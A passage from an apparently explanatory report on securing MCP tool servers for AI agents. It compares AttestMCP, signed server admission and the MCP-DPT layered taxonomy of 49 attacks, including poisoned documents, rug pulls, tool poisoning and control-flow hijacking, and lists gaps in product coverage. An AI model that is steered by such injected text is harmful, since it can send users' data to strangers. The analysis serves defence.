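| Origin labels | Sampling requests that looked like the user's own words | No |
| Limits on data flow between servers | Attacks across servers, and injections that needed a second server | No |

The limits on data flow are the most likely source of the gain against cross-server attacks, because strict isolation alone produced the same 8.7%. They may also explain much of the fall for injected documents. An honest file server with a valid certificate would deliver a poisoned document unchanged, so the certificate and the check value could not have helped. According to the paper, the protocol layer cannot solve this problem.

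The role of certificates is harder to judge because the paper does not report which setting AttestMCP used for unsigned servers in the test, or whether the hostile server had a certificate. AttestMCP can accept unsigned servers with a warning, ask the user about them, or reject them. If the client refused to connect to the hostile server, that alone would have stopped many of the attacks, and any host with a list of approved servers could get the same result.

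Settling this would require repeating the test with one part switched on at a time. Maloyan and Namiot also did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. The median delay they report, 8.3 milliseconds per message, covers the cryptographic checks but not the time a user spends answering questions.

AttestMCP ran as an added layer on the client's side. This weakens the paper's conclusion that MCP needs a new protocol-level defence, at least for data flow. The host knows which connection each result came from, so it can ask before passing data on, even if no server has adopted the extension.

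*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) relies more openly on the host. Its design is meant to let an agent called Enclawed safely use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without changing MCP. A server publishes a signed statement of its clearance, meaning how sensitive the data it handles may be. The host checks the signature before sending any call, then allows only the tools listed for that server. Every decision goes into a log designed to reveal tampering.

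Unlike AttestMCP's certificate, the list of tools would let a company admit a mail server and permit its search tool but not the tool that sends messages. Like other name-based rules, however, the list does not restrict who receives the mail if the company permits sending.

### Assigning each attack to a layer

AttestMCP puts several defences into one extension. MCP-DPT, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues published in April 2026, lists 49 attacks and divides the responsibility for stopping them among six layers: the model's provider, the host, the client or its development kit, the server, the network transport, and the registries and supply chain through which users get servers.

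Each attack has a primary and a secondary defence point. The primary point is the earliest place where somebody has enough information and control to prevent the attack. The secondary point limits the damage if the primary defence fails. For a rug pull, in which a tool becomes malicious after approval, the primary point is the registry and the secondary point is the host.

This example also shows why the placement of defences is open to dispute. A registry can review the tool when its developer submits it, but the hostile change comes later and may happen on a remote server the registry does not control. The registry also cannot help a user who connects to a server by typing in its address. A host that compares hashes on every fetch is better placed to catch a changed description.

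The transport layer raises a different difficulty because no single party owns it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues place DNS rebinding in this layer. In this attack, a website gets the user's browser to contact a server on the user's own machine. But the specification assigns the main defence to the server, which MUST check where each request came from and reject those from an invalid source. A company looking for a network product to solve the problem could overlook that its server lacks this check.

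The placements are the researchers' judgments, based on who owns each layer and what that party can see. They did not test whether a defence works better in one layer than in another. Their scheme is most useful as a checklist for finding attacks that nobody has taken responsibility for defending against.

### Gaps in the available products

Rostamzadeh and colleagues then compared the 49 attacks with 13 existing defences, including scanners, gateways and programs that monitor tool calls. They counted an attack as covered if a product's design could reasonably detect, block or limit it. The table shows the highest score any single product received in each layer.

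| Layer | Attacks assigned to it | Highest coverage by one product |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 9 | 44% |
| Host | 13 | 38% |
| Client or development kit | 11 | 36% |
| Server | 6 | 50% |
| Transport | 4 | 50% |
| Registry and supply chain | 6 | 100% |

These percentages measure what a product is designed to address. A scanner that misses most poisoned descriptions could still count as covering tool poisoning. Some are also based on very few attacks. For example, 50% of the transport layer means two attacks out of four.

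The paper is inconsistent about where the gaps in protection are. Its abstract describes the supply chain as poorly defended, while its results say that registries have some of the strongest protection. The text says that only one product covers any transport attacks, but the summary table lists 25% coverage for two others. The same table lists ToolHive, which manages the deployment of servers, as covering all six registry attacks, but the detailed table marks it as not covering tool poisoning, one of the six. A company should therefore check a product's features before relying on its score.

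The gap at the host is more convincing because it does not depend on one disputed score. The host has more attacks assigned to it than any other layer, and no product covers half of them. None of the 13 defences covers control-flow hijacking, in which hostile text leads the model to make a different series of tool calls from the one the task needs. Running several of these products together could cover more of the other attacks, but no combination of them would cover control-flow hijacking.

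Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend that hosts check calls against a policy, narrow the permissions they grant and keep auditable records. They found that current products concentrate on tools, probably because tool descriptions and results are the easiest parts to inspect. A scanner can find nothing wrong with a mail tool even when the model is about to use it to send meeting minutes to a stranger.
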